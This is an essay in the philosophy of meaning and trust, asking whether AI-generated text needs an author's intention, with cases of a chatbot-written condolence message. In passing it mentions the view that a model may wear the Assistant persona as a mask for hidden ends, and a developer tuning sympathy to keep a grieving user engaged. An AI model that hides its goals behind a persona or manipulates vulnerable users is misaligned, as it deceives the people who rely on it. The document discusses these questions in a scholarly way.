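# Does the Meaning of AI Outputs Depend on an Author's Intentions, and Why Does It Matter for Trust?

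## What a message can mean, and who could have meant it

Authorial intention is what the maker of a text or picture meant it to convey. Critics have argued since the mid-twentieth century over how far that intention settles what a work means, and philosophers of language have a parallel argument about ordinary remarks. People in both debates could usually assume that someone had made the work or remark on purpose. Large language models (LLMs), programs trained on human writing to generate text, put that assumption in doubt. Chatbots built on them produce letters, poems and conversation that read as if someone meant them, and it is unclear who, if anyone, did. People often accept a message partly because of who they think is behind it, so this doubt affects trust.

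A woman whose father died last week reads this message on her phone: "I am so sorry. Your father was proud of you." In case A, a friend wrote it. In case B, the friend had a chatbot write it and sent it in his own name. In case C, the woman has been typing to a chatbot about the death, and the message is its reply.

### Sentence meaning, speaker meaning and work meaning

Sentence meaning is what words mean by the conventions of their language. Anyone who knows English and found the note on a scrap of paper would gather that some father had been proud of his child. (Some philosophers deny that a chatbot's output has even this much, for reasons that go back to Paul Grice's analysis of meaning in terms of intentions.)

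Speaker meaning is what a person intends to get across by using words on a particular occasion, and it can go well beyond what the sentence means. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, a diner who asks "Can you pass the salt?" means that the other person should pass it. Speaker meaning does not even require a sentence, since someone can answer "How are you feeling?" by pulling a bottle of aspirin from her handbag. In case A, the friend may know that the woman quarrelled with her father in the spring, and he may mean that she should stop blaming herself, though that is not part of the words' dictionary meaning. He hopes she will reach this conclusion by recognising that he wants her to. Philosophers call this a communicative intention, meaning that the speaker intends an audience to believe or do something by recognising that very intention.

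The two kinds of meaning sometimes differ by accident. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, imagine a doctor who mistakenly texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", a message meant for the doctor's child. The nurse carries out a patient's test at four and can fairly claim to have followed instructions, although the doctor did not intend to give any.

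Work meaning is what a poem, story or picture as a whole is about or conveys, beyond its literal content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation* gives the examples of asking what Kafka's *Metamorphosis* is about and, on a smaller scale, whether the conch in *Lord of the Flies* stands for civilisation. A condolence text hardly raises such questions, but it would if somebody printed it as a two-line poem titled "What He Never Told Me". The ten words might then be about a silence between father and daughter, and the "I" might be a character. Theorists disagree about whether such a reading is settled by the maker's plan, by convention, or by informed readers' best guess about the plan.

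A speaker is sincere when they believe or feel what they express. "I am so sorry" expresses a feeling, while "Your father was proud of you" expresses a belief about a dead man. A friend could therefore be sincere in only one half of the note, if they were truly sorry but made up the pride to be kind.

Philosophers dispute the exact definition of sincerity. On the account that John Searle and others defend, people speak sincerely when they have the state of mind their words express. Ridge (2006), in *Sincerity and Expressivism*, argues instead that speakers need only believe that they have the state of mind they believe their words express. The two accounts can give different results when people misjudge their own states of mind. If the friend is sure that he is sorry but actually feels nothing much, he is insincere by Searle's test but not by Ridge's. Ridge also separates insincere speech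 from speech that is merely non-sincere, a distinction that bears on case C. A swindler who writes the note to get at the inheritance is insincere. An actor who speaks the same line on stage is merely non-sincere, because he isn't sorry either but doesn't pretend to the audience that he is.

### How a chatbot comes to produce the note

In case A, a man thought about a bereaved friend and typed the note. Cases B and C have longer histories, and at each step someone intended something.

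Developers first train a language model on an immense number of examples of other people's writing, which they gather from across the internet and clean. In this stage, called pre-training, the model learns to predict how a document continues. The training adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model's network, called weights, until the predictions improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The examples include things like condolence letters, memorial pages and novels with funerals in them. The people who wrote these meant what they wrote, but they wrote about their own dead, and none of them had this father in mind.

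*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on the blog of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs more than a stock of phrases. It has to represent what Linda and David believe and want, and what the story's implied author is trying to do. The post compares a pre-trained model to an author with a large cast of characters.

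The developer then narrows the range of characters the model plays. The model receives documents laid out as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and it completes the Assistant's part. In post-training, developers adjust the model's weights to make these completions more helpful and less harmful. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the outputs that people prefer. Developers also aim for a particular manner. Anthropic trains its chatbot Claude to respond "warmly and empathetically", according to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the longer post. The default style in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced a since-revised version of the company's public rules for its models, was "warm, empathetic, and helpful". So a developer can reasonably be said to intend that a grieving user get a gentle answer.

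That intention is general, though, and Stone and Stojnić develop this point by comparing chatbots with older machine-made text. A bank's form letter also addresses strangers as "you", but its designers decided what each letter would tell its reader. With a chatbot, nobody at the company has decided what each message will say. The reward model, the scoring system used in training, tracks the pooled preferences of paid raters, and no engineer decided that a note to this woman should mention pride.

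The next party is the operator, the business that builds a product on the model. It may be the developer itself, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT, or a separate company that runs, say, a customer service chatbot on someone else's system. Operators steer the model with standing instructions, often called a system prompt, that the model receives with each conversation. In that same version of its rules, OpenAI, which calls the operator the "developer", ranked its own instructions first, the operator's second and the user's third. Most operators intend only a tone or a range of topics. But a funeral home could instruct its chatbot to tell every visitor that the person they lost was proud of them. Somebody would then have intended almost exactly the second sentence of the note, but for every visitor and without knowing whether it was true.

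Then the user types a request, and cases B and C differ in who that user is. In case B the user is the friend. He might write "condolence text, two lines", or he might write that the father told him at a wedding how proud he was, and ask for help putting that gently. The idea in the message's second sentence comes from him only if he writes the longer request. In case C the user is the bereaved woman, who is also the audience. If she has typed "I never knew what he thought of me", she may be hoping for that reply, but hoping for a message is different from meaning something by it.

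The words themselves arrive one at a time. Given everything so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next word (strictly, for each word or fragment of a word), the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of the whole note is the product of the steps:

P(note | prompt) = P("I" | prompt) × P("am" | prompt, "I") × P("so" | prompt, "I am") × …

Suppose, using invented figures, that after "Your father was" the model gives "proud" a probability of 40 percent and "a" 25 percent, with the rest spread over thousands of alternatives. One run produces the note the woman reads. Another produces "Your father was a good man", and no person chose between the two. By itself this proves little, since a friend looking for the right words could also have chosen different ones. Many newer systems generate intermediate reasoning before the reply, which might include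 a line such as "she is grieving, keep it short". Researchers dispute whether such a line is a plan to console her. Stone and Stojnić think these additions only make it harder to attribute communicative intentions to a system, because the basis for its choices becomes less transparent.

In case B, the friend reads the software's draft, perhaps asks for another, and presses send. People select and publish words on purpose, and a man who picks a printed card from a rack also means something by it. How much he means depends on whether he read the card. In case C, the output goes straight to the woman without anyone selecting it.

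That leaves two candidates inside the system, the model and the character. Stone and Stojnić doubt that the model has the right sort of aims, since its training scores whole texts rather than success in conveying a particular thought. The philosopher David Chalmers is more willing to find something like a mind in the system. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes chatbots as quasi-agents with "quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires", and says that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware.

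Marks and colleagues focus on the Assistant. They argue that it makes sense to discuss the beliefs and goals of a character in a generated story even where it would be rash to ascribe them to the model, much as people discuss the psychology of Hamlet. An audience can wonder whether Hamlet means his apology to Laertes without supposing that the actor has wronged anybody. They leave open whether anything besides the character has goals. On one view they describe, the model is an alien creature that uses the Assistant as a mask for its own ends. On the opposite view, the model is a neutral engine, and any goals that show up in the text belong to the character. They also consider an implied author behind the Assistant, whose plot the character does not know.

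### Relying on a source and trusting a speaker

Many philosophers follow Annette Baier in distinguishing trust from mere reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* illustrates the distinction with an alarm clock. A person who relies on the clock may be disappointed when it fails, but she isn't betrayed. Most of these philosophers think trust is reliance plus some further element, but they disagree about what that element is. Baier thought it was reliance on the other person's goodwill. Critics reply that people trust strangers without presuming any goodwill, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Some theorists treat trust as only a judgement that depending on someone carries little risk, which doesn't distinguish trusting people from relying on clocks.

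For much useful language, reliance is enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a railway employee who reads out that the next London train departs at 4 pm and does not care whether any passenger believes it. The employee's indifference does not matter to passengers, because they depend on the timetable and the railway's record of keeping to it. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) connects learning from chatbots with learning from scientific instruments, and the comparison fits much of case C. If the woman asks the chatbot how to register a death, she can reasonably go by how often it gets such things right, and she can check the answer.

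The chatbot's good record on paperwork is little evidence that her father was proud of her. The chatbot never met him, and unless she typed in something he said or did, its sentence is based on what people usually write to the bereaved. The friend in case A may have heard it from her father. So the cases can differ in reliability. To see what else separates them, we can suppose that the father's pride was no secret, that the system had good evidence of it, and that the second sentence is equally likely to be true in all three cases.

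In case A the woman can still trust more than the accuracy of a sentence. She assumes that her friend believes what he wrote, is sorry, and wanted her to know both. If she learned that he felt nothing and had copied a stock phrase, the sentence about her father would be no less true, but she would have reason to feel let down by him.

Case B depends on what the friend did. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (Wang and Luppi, 2026) examines a similar practice in romantic life, using 131 public posts, videos and articles about people who use AI to word or interpret messages to partners. One Reddit user wrote, in the researchers' light paraphrase, "The feeling was already there—I just needed help putting it into words". Wang and Luppi distinguish having a feeling from wording it, and observe that only the wording is easy to hand over, as people have long done with greeting cards and eloquent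 friends. But they add that choosing words for someone means anticipating how that person will take them, so a chatbot that does more than fix the spelling also interprets the recipient. Their sample leans toward hidden and disputed uses, and they make no claim about how common the practice is.

If the friend felt and believed what the draft says and adopted it as his own, the woman is right to trust that he means it, though she may still mind that the phrasing was not his. If he pasted the text without reading it, he sent the message but was hardly its speaker, and her trust is misplaced. She cannot tell from the message which of these happened.

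In case C there is no friend to trust in that way. She might trust the developer to have built the system with care, and could feel betrayed if she learned that it had tuned the sympathy to keep her typing. But trusting a company's conduct doesn't settle whether anyone is sorry. Marks and colleagues caution that even if developers left a model's emotional language alone, the model would probably just mimic the expressions common in its training text. "Your father was proud of you" can be true whoever or whatever produced it, but the note's first sentence, "I am so sorry," is true only if the one it refers to is sorry. In case C, the candidates for that "I" include a model, a character, and Chalmers's virtual entity that lasts as long as the conversation.

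## Arguments about art and literature: does the maker's intention fix the meaning?

Most literary critics take the "I" in a poem to be its speaker, so they won't ask whether the writer of "What He Never Told Me" was sorry. Critics disagree about how to establish what the poem as a whole conveys. Actual intentionalists ask what the real maker intended, and most add that the words must be able to carry that meaning. Conventionalists rely on the conventions of language and art, without appealing to the maker. Hypothetical intentionalists ask what informed readers would most reasonably think the author intended, and some mean an imagined author rather than the real one. These positions developed in disputes over human writers, and supporters of each now have to decide how to treat words that no human chose.

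### The intentional fallacy and the death of the author

Critics in the early twentieth century often explained a poem through the poet's life. The critic William Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley attacked this approach in *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946, reprinted 1954), where they held that an author's design is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging the success of a literary work. Wimsatt later explained that they had meant this to apply to the work's meaning too. Their main argument is that if a poet did what she intended, the poem shows it and nobody needs her diary, and if she failed, the diary records something that never got into the poem, so it is evidence about her and not about the poem.

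On Beardsley's view, meaning comes from convention. He imagined a sculptor who says his statue symbolizes human destiny. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beardsley thought that the sculptor's saying so does not make it true. If the statue shows a man in a cage, viewers can find the theme in it because confinement is a conventional image for human destiny.

The essay's worked example of private meaning is a John Donne poem about a parting, which contrasts a "moving of th'earth" that frightens people with a greater but harmless "trepidation of the spheares". A scholar who knew from Donne's letters and sermons that he followed the new astronomy took the moving earth to be Copernicus's earth, circling the sun. Wimsatt and Beardsley thought it was an earthquake, because the earth's orbit is smooth and never stops, while Donne's frightened people work out what the movement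 "did and meant", as they would after a tremor. They allowed that Donne may well have had Copernicus in mind, but argued that the scholar had preferred private evidence to the English language. They still accepted biographical evidence of how an author or a small circle used a word, because that use is part of the word's history and helps show what it means.

Prompts and chat logs are a new kind of private evidence. Jason Allen won a Colorado State Fair art competition in 2022 with a picture he made on the image generator Midjourney. According to the philosopher Anthony Cross, Allen spent hours on the prompt and considers it central to the work, but has declined to publish it (*Tool, Collaborator, or Participant*). A strict follower of Wimsatt and Beardsley would not need the prompt to interpret the picture, just as they would not need Donne's letters to interpret his poems.

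Their dilemma wrongly assumes that a successful intention always shows in the text. Readers of Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* still argue about whether its ghosts are real. James could have intended them to be real and written a story consistent with that, without the text revealing his intention. E. D. Hirsch, the critic who led the defence of authorial intention, doubted that convention alone could establish a single meaning. Beardsley replied that attention to the coherence of the whole work usually rules out all but one reading.

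Hirsch's other case was irony. Daniel Defoe's pamphlet *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters* called for harsh measures against religious dissenters, and many of its first readers thought it was sincere, although Defoe meant it as satire. Beardsley answered that a text is ironic only if it gives readers some chance of recognizing the irony. Suppose a chatbot produced Defoe's pamphlet word for word, once for a satirist and once for a persecutor. On Hirsch's view, only the satirist's pamphlet could be ironic. Conventionalists have to give both the same meaning, unless they consider who issued each one and in what circumstances.

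The French critic Roland Barthes went further in *The Death of the Author* (1967). The essay starts with a sentence from a story by Balzac that celebrates a woman's fears and whims, though the "woman" is a castrato in disguise. Barthes asks who is speaking. It could be the deluded hero, Balzac the man, Balzac the professional author with literary ideas about femininity, or the common wisdom of the time, and Barthes thinks nobody can ever know. He argues that writers can only combine phrases and ideas that others made before them, so a text is "a tissue of citations". Giving a text an author, in his view, imposes a "stop clause" on it, which fixes a final meaning. He thinks the text's many strands come together in the reader.

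If readers alone determine a text's meaning, it is hard to see how any of them could be wrong. The philosopher Sofie Vlaad raises this objection in *Texts Without Authors* (2025), which applies the debate to AI writing. Vlaad points out that nobody can correctly read Orwell's *Animal Farm* as an allegory of the 2016 US election, because Orwell published it decades earlier. Barthes has a partial defence, since his reader is no particular person but "a man without history, without biography, without psychology", though he does not explain how such a reader would rule out the 2016 interpretation.

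Lamarque (1990) separates several claims that people may be making when they invoke Barthes's slogan, "the death of the author." The slogan could mean that writers no longer have a special legal and social standing, which is false, since they still own copyrights and face libel suits. It could mean that critics should stop explaining books by their authors' personalities, a view that most critics accept and that Barthes shares with Wimsatt and Beardsley. Or it could mean that people should give up the idea of a text with a unified, determinate meaning. Lamarque thinks that Barthes and Michel Foucault meant this third, most radical claim, and that it gets much of its plausibility from the modest one about personalities. The difference matters for AI because, if the modest claim is true, readers can ignore a poet's biography, but it doesn't follow that a text needs no writer.

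The two founding essays of anti-intentionalism don't cover ordinary messages. Wimsatt and Beardsley contrast poems with practical messages, which are "successful if and only if we correctly infer the intention". Barthes describes what happens when someone recounts an action "for intransitive ends", without aiming to act directly on reality. Condolence texts and doctors' instructions are practical messages. So even by the anti-intentionalists' own arguments, the woman who suspects that her friend pasted his note from a chatbot has good reason to ask what he meant by it.

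### Meaning as what the author meant

Hirsch, in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967), separated meaning from significance. Meaning is what an author wanted to convey by particular words, provided that readers can share it through those words. Significance is the relation between that meaning and anything else, such as a reader's own circumstances. Someone who finds the 2016 election in *Animal Farm* has found significance, but the book's meaning has not changed since 1945. Hirsch's best argument for this view is that without the author's meaning as the standard, critics have no principled way to choose between readings.

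The proviso about sharing rules out private meanings. Without it, to use Vlaad's example, an author who wrote "the apple is red" and meant that the banana is yellow would have written about a banana. Failed intentions are harder to handle. A novelist might try to write a tragic death and produce a scene that nobody could find tragic. Some intentionalists conclude that the scene has no meaning where the words don't match the intention. Moderate intentionalists hold that convention fixes the meaning there, and so give up the claim that intention alone fixes it.

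The philosopher Noël Carroll gave a different reason to care about the real author, based on conversation. People who talk with a friend want to know what the friend has in mind, and a clever interpretation that the friend never intended would not satisfy them. Carroll argued that readers stand in roughly this relation to a writer and so have the same interest in understanding the person correctly. The comparison is limited because Homer, unlike a friend, cannot correct a misunderstanding. A chatbot can answer questions about what it wrote, but it is doubtful that there is anyone there for the reader to understand.

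In "Against Theory" (1982), Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels defended an extreme form of intentionalism. They imagined a walker on a beach who finds marks in the sand that spell out a stanza by Wordsworth. The walker reads it without wondering where it came from. Then a wave washes up, recedes, and leaves the second stanza below the first. The walker must now decide whether some agent wrote the lines, perhaps a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or the water left the marks by accident. If it was an accident, they held, the marks only resemble words. They concluded that a text's meaning is simply what its author intended, so critics cannot choose whether to consult intentions, and no theory is needed to get from intention to meaning. Their targets included both Hirsch and Paul de Man, a critic who held that meaning is indeterminate, according to Critical Inquiry's summary of *Against Theory*,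 the book that grew out of the essay.

Knapp and Michaels wrote that whether computers can speak depends on whether they can have intentions, which the wave poem cannot settle. Their view implies that a chatbot's output is meaningless if nobody, machine or human, meant anything by it, but it leaves open whether anyone did.

Many readers resist the beach example because they can still read the second stanza after they learn that the sea left it there. Michaels, in *Reply to Suther and Bewes*, grants that this is a practical problem, since someone who has seen a poem in the sand can't unsee it. He suggests imagining the marks as a camera records them, as shapes that it doesn't read. His deeper argument is against conventionalists, who say that the rules of English give the stanza its meaning. He argues that a critic who picks English, and not some other code in which the same shapes might mean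 something else, has already asked which rules the writer was following. A conventionalist can reply that a language model produces English because it learned from people who followed those rules, though this dispute belongs to the philosophy of language.

Michaels also argues, as Hirsch did, that without intention nobody can misunderstand. Suppose a boy tells a friend "You're looking better", and one hearer takes the remark as kind and another as critical. If neither cares what he meant, they are treating the sentence as an inkblot, and neither can be mistaken.

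The critic Timothy Bewes, whose work Michaels had attacked, accepts that intentions matter but denies that they settle a work's meaning. In *What if?*, Bewes cites Toni Morrison's study of American fiction, which found the history of African Americans in the work of Hemingway and other white writers, whatever those writers intended. Michaels answers that Hemingway did mean to describe a Black crewman with a slur and to make him a foil for a white hero. On Michaels's account, Hemingway could mean something racist without having the concept of racism. Bewes complains that Michaels keeps widening his idea of intention to cover whatever critics find, until the two of them hardly disagree.

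Bewes may be right that little separates his view from Michaels's when the books are by human beings, and Knapp and Michaels themselves said in 1982 that the dispute had no practical stakes. It does have practical stakes for machine-written books. Bewes would accept intention as the purposiveness of the work itself, roughly the way its parts serve an end, and a generated novella might have that. Michaels holds that a work cannot be separated from the act of writing it, so without that act there is no work to interpret.

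### Authors whom readers work out for themselves

Jerrold Levinson proposed a middle position, now known as hypothetical intentionalism. He treated a literary work as an utterance by a particular person in a particular setting, and held that it means what its proper audience would most reasonably take that person to have intended. The audience may draw on the author's period, earlier books and public reputation, but not on private diaries. In Levinson's view, the author's actual intentions still decide what kind of thing the work is, such as a poem rather than a shopping list.

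On Levinson's view, a work's meaning doesn't depend on what its author failed to convey or kept secret. Suppose a diary turned up in which William Golding wrote that the conch in *Lord of the Flies* was just a handy way to make a noise. Readers who follow Levinson could still take it to stand for civilisation, provided that the public evidence best supported that reading. Actual intentionalists such as Carroll think this is backwards. They argue that a hypothesis about someone's intention is an attempt to find that intention, so readers who learn the truth should drop a hypothesis that got it wrong.

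In "The Postulated Author" (1981), Alexander Nehamas tied meaning less closely to the real writer. He argued that to interpret a text is to treat it as someone's action and ask what sort of person would have done it, and why. In his view, readers construct an author who fits the text, and that author means whatever the text can reasonably support, including things the historical writer never thought of. But the postulated author must be someone the writer could have been, with the language and beliefs of the time, so a postulated Orwell could not allude to 2016.

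Failed and private intentions are not a problem for this view, because readers credit the constructed author only with intentions that the text supports. But more than one such author may fit. The ten words and title of "What He Never Told Me" fit a poet who wants to comfort grieving daughters as well as they fit a bitter one who thinks the father's pride is a lie that people tell at funerals. If the poet were known, their other poems and the date of publication would narrow the choice.

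### Vlaad's argument that AI texts have meanings but no authors

Vlaad assumes that language models work mainly by recognising patterns and have no intentional attitudes toward what they generate. She concludes that a model is not an author. She also rules out the person who writes the prompt, because that person generates none of the text and does not know in advance what it will contain. She does not defend her assumption about models herself, but cites papers by the philosophers John Searle (1980) and Ned Block (1981) in an endnote. If tests on current models show that they plan what they write, the model becomes a possible author again, and her argument needs a different premise.

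Some philosophers would also deny that the output is a text. Jorge Gracia, for example, holds that a text must come from an intentional agent. Vlaad responds by distinguishing three categories. *King Lear* is a traditional text, because an author made it on purpose. Rocks that the wind happens to arrange into a verse of Shakespeare are an illusory text, which only looks like writing. If an artist photographs the rocks, titles the result "Shakespeare Rocks", and presents it to the art world as something to read, the verse becomes open to interpretation, even though the artist is the author only of the photograph. Vlaad calls this an artificial text, which no agent composed but which counts as a text because a curator presented it as one. Her AI examples include *ReRites*, twelve volumes of poetry that David Jhave Johnston arranged and edited from machine output in 2017 and 2018. The rocks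 resemble the wave poem, but Vlaad thinks a curator can turn such marks into a text, whereas Knapp and Michaels thought only an author could.

Vlaad next argues that some artificial texts have a fixed meaning beyond what their sentences literally say. One example is Caroline Bergvall's *Via*, which sets the opening of Dante's *Inferno* in Italian beside 47 English translations. The work as a whole is plainly about translation, though no single passage is. Another is *Death of an Author*, a detective novella that the novelist Stephen Marche produced almost entirely with ChatGPT and similar models. In it, a literary critic investigates the murder of a celebrated novelist, becomes a suspect, and gets involved with an AI company. Vlaad reads it as a story about people and AI that also mirrors how it was made. She grants that many other artificial texts probably have no fixed meaning.

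For the cases that have a meaning, Vlaad takes six candidate theories of what fixes it from a 2006 survey by the philosopher Sherri Irvin. The table applies them to *Death of an Author* twice, first on Vlaad's assumption that it has no author and then on the assumption that Marche is its author.

| Theory | What fixes a work's meaning | The novella with no author | The novella with Marche as author |
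| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme actual intentionalism | The author's intention, whatever the words conventionally mean | Nothing | Marche's intention |
| Modest actual intentionalism, strict | The author's intention where the words allow it; elsewhere nothing | Nothing | Marche's intention where it fits the words |
| Modest actual intentionalism, lenient | The author's intention where the words allow it; elsewhere convention, or the passage stays ambiguous | Convention | Marche's intention where it fits, convention elsewhere |
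| Conventionalism | Convention, for some theorists together with context | Convention | Convention |
| Hypothetical intentionalism, actual author | Informed readers' best hypothesis about the real author's intention | Nothing, since there is no one to form a hypothesis about | Readers' best hypothesis about Marche |
| Hypothetical intentionalism, postulated author | Readers' best hypothesis about an ideal author's intention | An ideal author's supposed intention | An ideal author's supposed intention |

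The third column gives her reasons for dropping four theories. Three imply that the novella has no meaning, which she thinks is plainly wrong. The fourth, lenient modest intentionalism, becomes conventionalism whenever there is no author.

Vlaad considers one defense of extreme intentionalism. The philosopher William Irwin, who uses a version of Hirsch's distinction, could say that the novella has no meaning but many significances. Vlaad replies that this may suit the Beatles' "I Am the Walrus", whose nonsense lyrics John Lennon did not intend to mean anything, but that the novella is the reverse case, one of "unintentional meaningfulness". If all its readers find the same significance, she says, it is less confusing to call that its meaning. But such agreement doesn't show that the novella has a meaning, because readers who share a culture may also agree on what they see in a cloud.

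Vlaad prefers the postulated author theory to conventionalism, the other remaining theory. She argues that conventionalism builds meaning up from words and passages, so it misses what a work conveys through its structure or its relation to how it was made. Under the postulated author theory, readers imagine an ideal author with full mastery of the language and reasonable aims, so they can ask why such an author would place 47 translations side by side.

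### Whether *Death of an Author* really lacks an author

Marche prompted the models and arranged their output into a book, published under the pen name Aidan Marchine. Vlaad's two reasons for denying authorship to people who prompt are weak in his case. She points out that prompters generate none of the text, but the art world often credits people who make nothing with their own hands. Cross mentions Jeff Koons, who calls himself the "idea person" and has admitted to relying entirely on assistants to fabricate his works. Cross also mentions film directors, who delegate lighting, photography and sets.

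Vlaad's other reason, that prompters don't know in advance what the text will say, would disqualify many poets. Wimsatt and Beardsley quote A. E. Housman's account of his afternoon walks after a pint of beer, when lines came to him "with sudden and unaccountable emotion". He didn't foresee them either, but he recognised them as what he wanted and kept them.

Vlaad offers a better way to divide the credit. She borrows from Christy Mag Uidhir the idea that someone is the author of a work *as* a certain kind of thing, so that a screenwriter is the author of a film as a script and the director is its author as a film. By that standard, Marche could be the author of the novella as a plotted detective story without being the author of its individual sentences. The meaning Vlaad finds in it is mostly in the plot and presentation. A murdered novelist, an AI company and a title that echoes Barthes,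 in a book that Marche chose to make with AI, look like one person's deliberate joke. If Marche did choose these things for that reason, lenient intentionalism and Levinson's theory both have an actual author whose intentions they can appeal to, and two of the four theories that Vlaad dropped apply again. Marche has a weaker claim to be the author of a particular simile that a model produced and he merely left in.

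*Via* raises the same difficulty more sharply, since Bergvall is a living poet who presumably set the translations side by side on purpose. So both works that Vlaad uses as evidence that texts without authors can have fixed meanings involve a person who could have intended exactly those meanings. A fairer test would be a story that a chatbot wrote in response to "tell me a story", and that a user liked and posted unchanged. This user resembles the photographer of the rocks. Conventionalism and the postulated author could still be used to explain the story's meaning, but it's much less obvious that the story has one fixed meaning.

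A further problem in such cases is that an ideal author, having full mastery of the language, never repeats an image by accident or falls into cliché. If the chatbot's story mentions rain eleven times, readers who assume such an author must look for a purpose, though the better explanation may be that models often repeat themselves. Nehamas required his postulated author to be someone the historical writer might have been. Vlaad's ideal author has no such link to a real writer, so the theory, though meant to handle failed intentions, ends up allowing no failures.

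Vlaad's case against conventionalism also depends on which version she has in mind. Wimsatt and Beardsley called poetry a feat of style that handles a complex of meaning "all at once", and Beardsley relied on the coherence of whole works to choose between readings, so they did not add up meanings sentence by sentence. Their view allows a critic to notice that *Via* consists of translations.

The self-reference in *Death of an Author* is harder for conventionalists to explain, because the novella's text doesn't show its provenance, the record of who or what made it and how. The philosopher Stephen Davies has argued that Beardsley's position allows for context, and Vlaad cites him without pursuing the point. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, critics who stress context hold that part of a work's identity comes from the circumstances of its making. Nobody can see that a painting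 was revolutionary without knowing what other painters were doing at the time. By the same reasoning, a conventionalist who admits context can take into account the public fact that a machine generated the prose. To recognize the self-reference, readers then need only that fact, the plot, and the familiar convention that a work can exemplify its own theme. Vlaad concedes that the postulated-author view risks collapsing into conventionalism, and the two views explain this example about equally well.

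The conventionalist and postulated-author views could give different answers if the book were a hoax and Marche had secretly written every sentence himself. A conventionalist who counts the actual circumstances of production would say that the novella never mirrored its own making and that readers who thought it did were wrong. On the postulated-author view, the answer depends on whether the best hypothesis must fit all the facts or only those that readers could know. On either view, readers depend on an honest account of how the book was made, because they can't confirm it from the prose.

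### Critics who deny that AI art can mean anything

Knapp and Michaels returned to the wave poem in 2023, when the journal that had published "Against Theory" held a forum on language models. According to the writing scholar Adam Katz in *Presence in Language Learning Models* (2023), they think ChatGPT's output isn't really text, and that people who take it to mean something are under a delusion, if sometimes a pleasant and harmless one. Their view allows that the friend who reads a chatbot's draft and sends it as his own means something by it, since he uses the words to say something. But a reply that goes straight from the chatbot to the bereaved woman would have no meaning unless someone can identify an agent who meant it.

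Katz responds with an example from the classroom. If meaning is identical to intention, a student's essay means whatever she intended, and she mainly intends to complete an assignment and get a good grade. Her argument is a guess at what the teacher will count as a strong one. A teacher who explains how the student stitched academic phrases together may give the best account of the essay, but the student would still not recognise it as what she meant. Without rejecting the identity of meaning and intention, Katz proposes a minimal notion of intention, speaking in order to be heard and writing in order to be read, and tries to extend it to language models within a human community. His example shows that fluent prose can be a poor guide to anyone's convictions even when a person wrote every word. It doesn't show that a text needs no writer, because the student at least intended to write an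 essay.

The ethicist Steven Kraaijeveld reaches a similar conclusion to Knapp and Michaels, using Arthur Danto's account of art. For Danto, an artwork has a meaning and embodies it, and viewers contribute interpretation. In *AI-generated art and fiction*, Kraaijeveld (2024) grants that AI products can have a physical form and that people will interpret them, but denies that they have any meaning to interpret. He compares them to paint accidentally spilled on a pavement. Viewers may admire the splash, but no reading of it is truer than another, which he calls a kind of "absolute relativism". He imagines ChatGPT writing, in 600 pages, the sequel to *The Brothers Karamazov* that Dostoevsky planned but never began. People could interpret it in many ways, he thinks, but it would still not be meaningful.

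Spilled paint is a better comparison for some images than for prose. A splash follows no conventions, whereas a generated novel follows the conventions of grammar, vocabulary and plot found in human writing, so a reader could be wrong about basic facts of the story. Kraaijeveld concedes in a footnote that some interpretations might be better than others, for instance more logically sound. His remaining claim is that the maker's intention doesn't make any interpretation correct, but conventionalists don't think correctness depends on that intention.

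Kraaijeveld also asks whether the person who prompts could supply the missing intention. He thinks not, because someone who commissions a portrait does not determine what it means. The comparison works for a one-line request, but less well when someone rejects forty versions, rewrites the request each time and retouches the last. Kraaijeveld allows that there may be a continuum, in which the output carries more intended meaning the more a person reshapes it. He leaves the question open, though he doubts that curation is enough.

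In *There's no such thing as AI art*, the philosopher Derek Matravers imagines asking an AI to imitate Agatha Christie's novels, Vivaldi's concertos and Titian's paintings. He expects that moderately expert judges would rank the imitations equal to the originals, so his objection to AI art does not depend on its quality. The maker may not matter to people who want only beauty, but Matravers argues that art also connects its audience with another mind that deliberately created a meaning. Unlike an AI, a human artist stakes something on each decision.

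Here "meaning" is partly something one person offers another, as it was for Carroll, whereas Vlaad and the conventionalists use the word for what a work is about. A generated novella could be about loneliness in their sense and still disappoint a reader who wanted contact with a lonely writer, because no such writer exists. The disappointment would be reasonable, but it would not show that the novella was about something else. The bereaved woman is in the same position with the chatbot's "I am so sorry".

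A work that a person makes with a machine can still have meaning even if the machine intends nothing. Cross describes Sofia Crespo's *Critically Extant* (2022), for which Crespo had an image generator depict endangered and extinct species. The pictures look very little like the animals, although the system trained on millions of public images. Cross sees the art in such works as the artist's probing of the system, which the images document. On this view, the meaning of Crespo's pictures depends on the generator's failure, and Crespo is the person who meant something by that failure.

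Some literary scholars see the missing author as an opportunity. In *The question of AI authorship*, Duman, van Heerden and Bas (2026) recall that Italo Calvino, in a 1967 lecture, called writers "writing machines" and said that a mechanical device could replace him. They suggest that readers approach machine-generated writing as what Umberto Eco called an open work, whose meaning unfolds as different people receive it. They argue that AI writing may fit this idea "even more radically" than human writing because readers have to supply the coherence themselves. They add that "the AI author is already dead", since its text does not originate in a consciousness.

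Barthes said the same of Balzac, who was conscious, so his argument did not depend on the author lacking consciousness. In the passage that Duman and colleagues quote, Eco says that each reader refashions "the original composition devised by the author" without harming its essence. Openness in that sense is a feature of something a person composed. A generated story may allow different readings just as well, and readers may enjoy it for that. But the more of its coherence they have to supply, the closer it comes to Michaels's inkblot, which nobody can misread because there is nothing to get wrong. Duman and colleagues say that whether AI text can pass as literature depends on its reception and on its framing, which people provide.

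## Arguments about language: do a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meaning?

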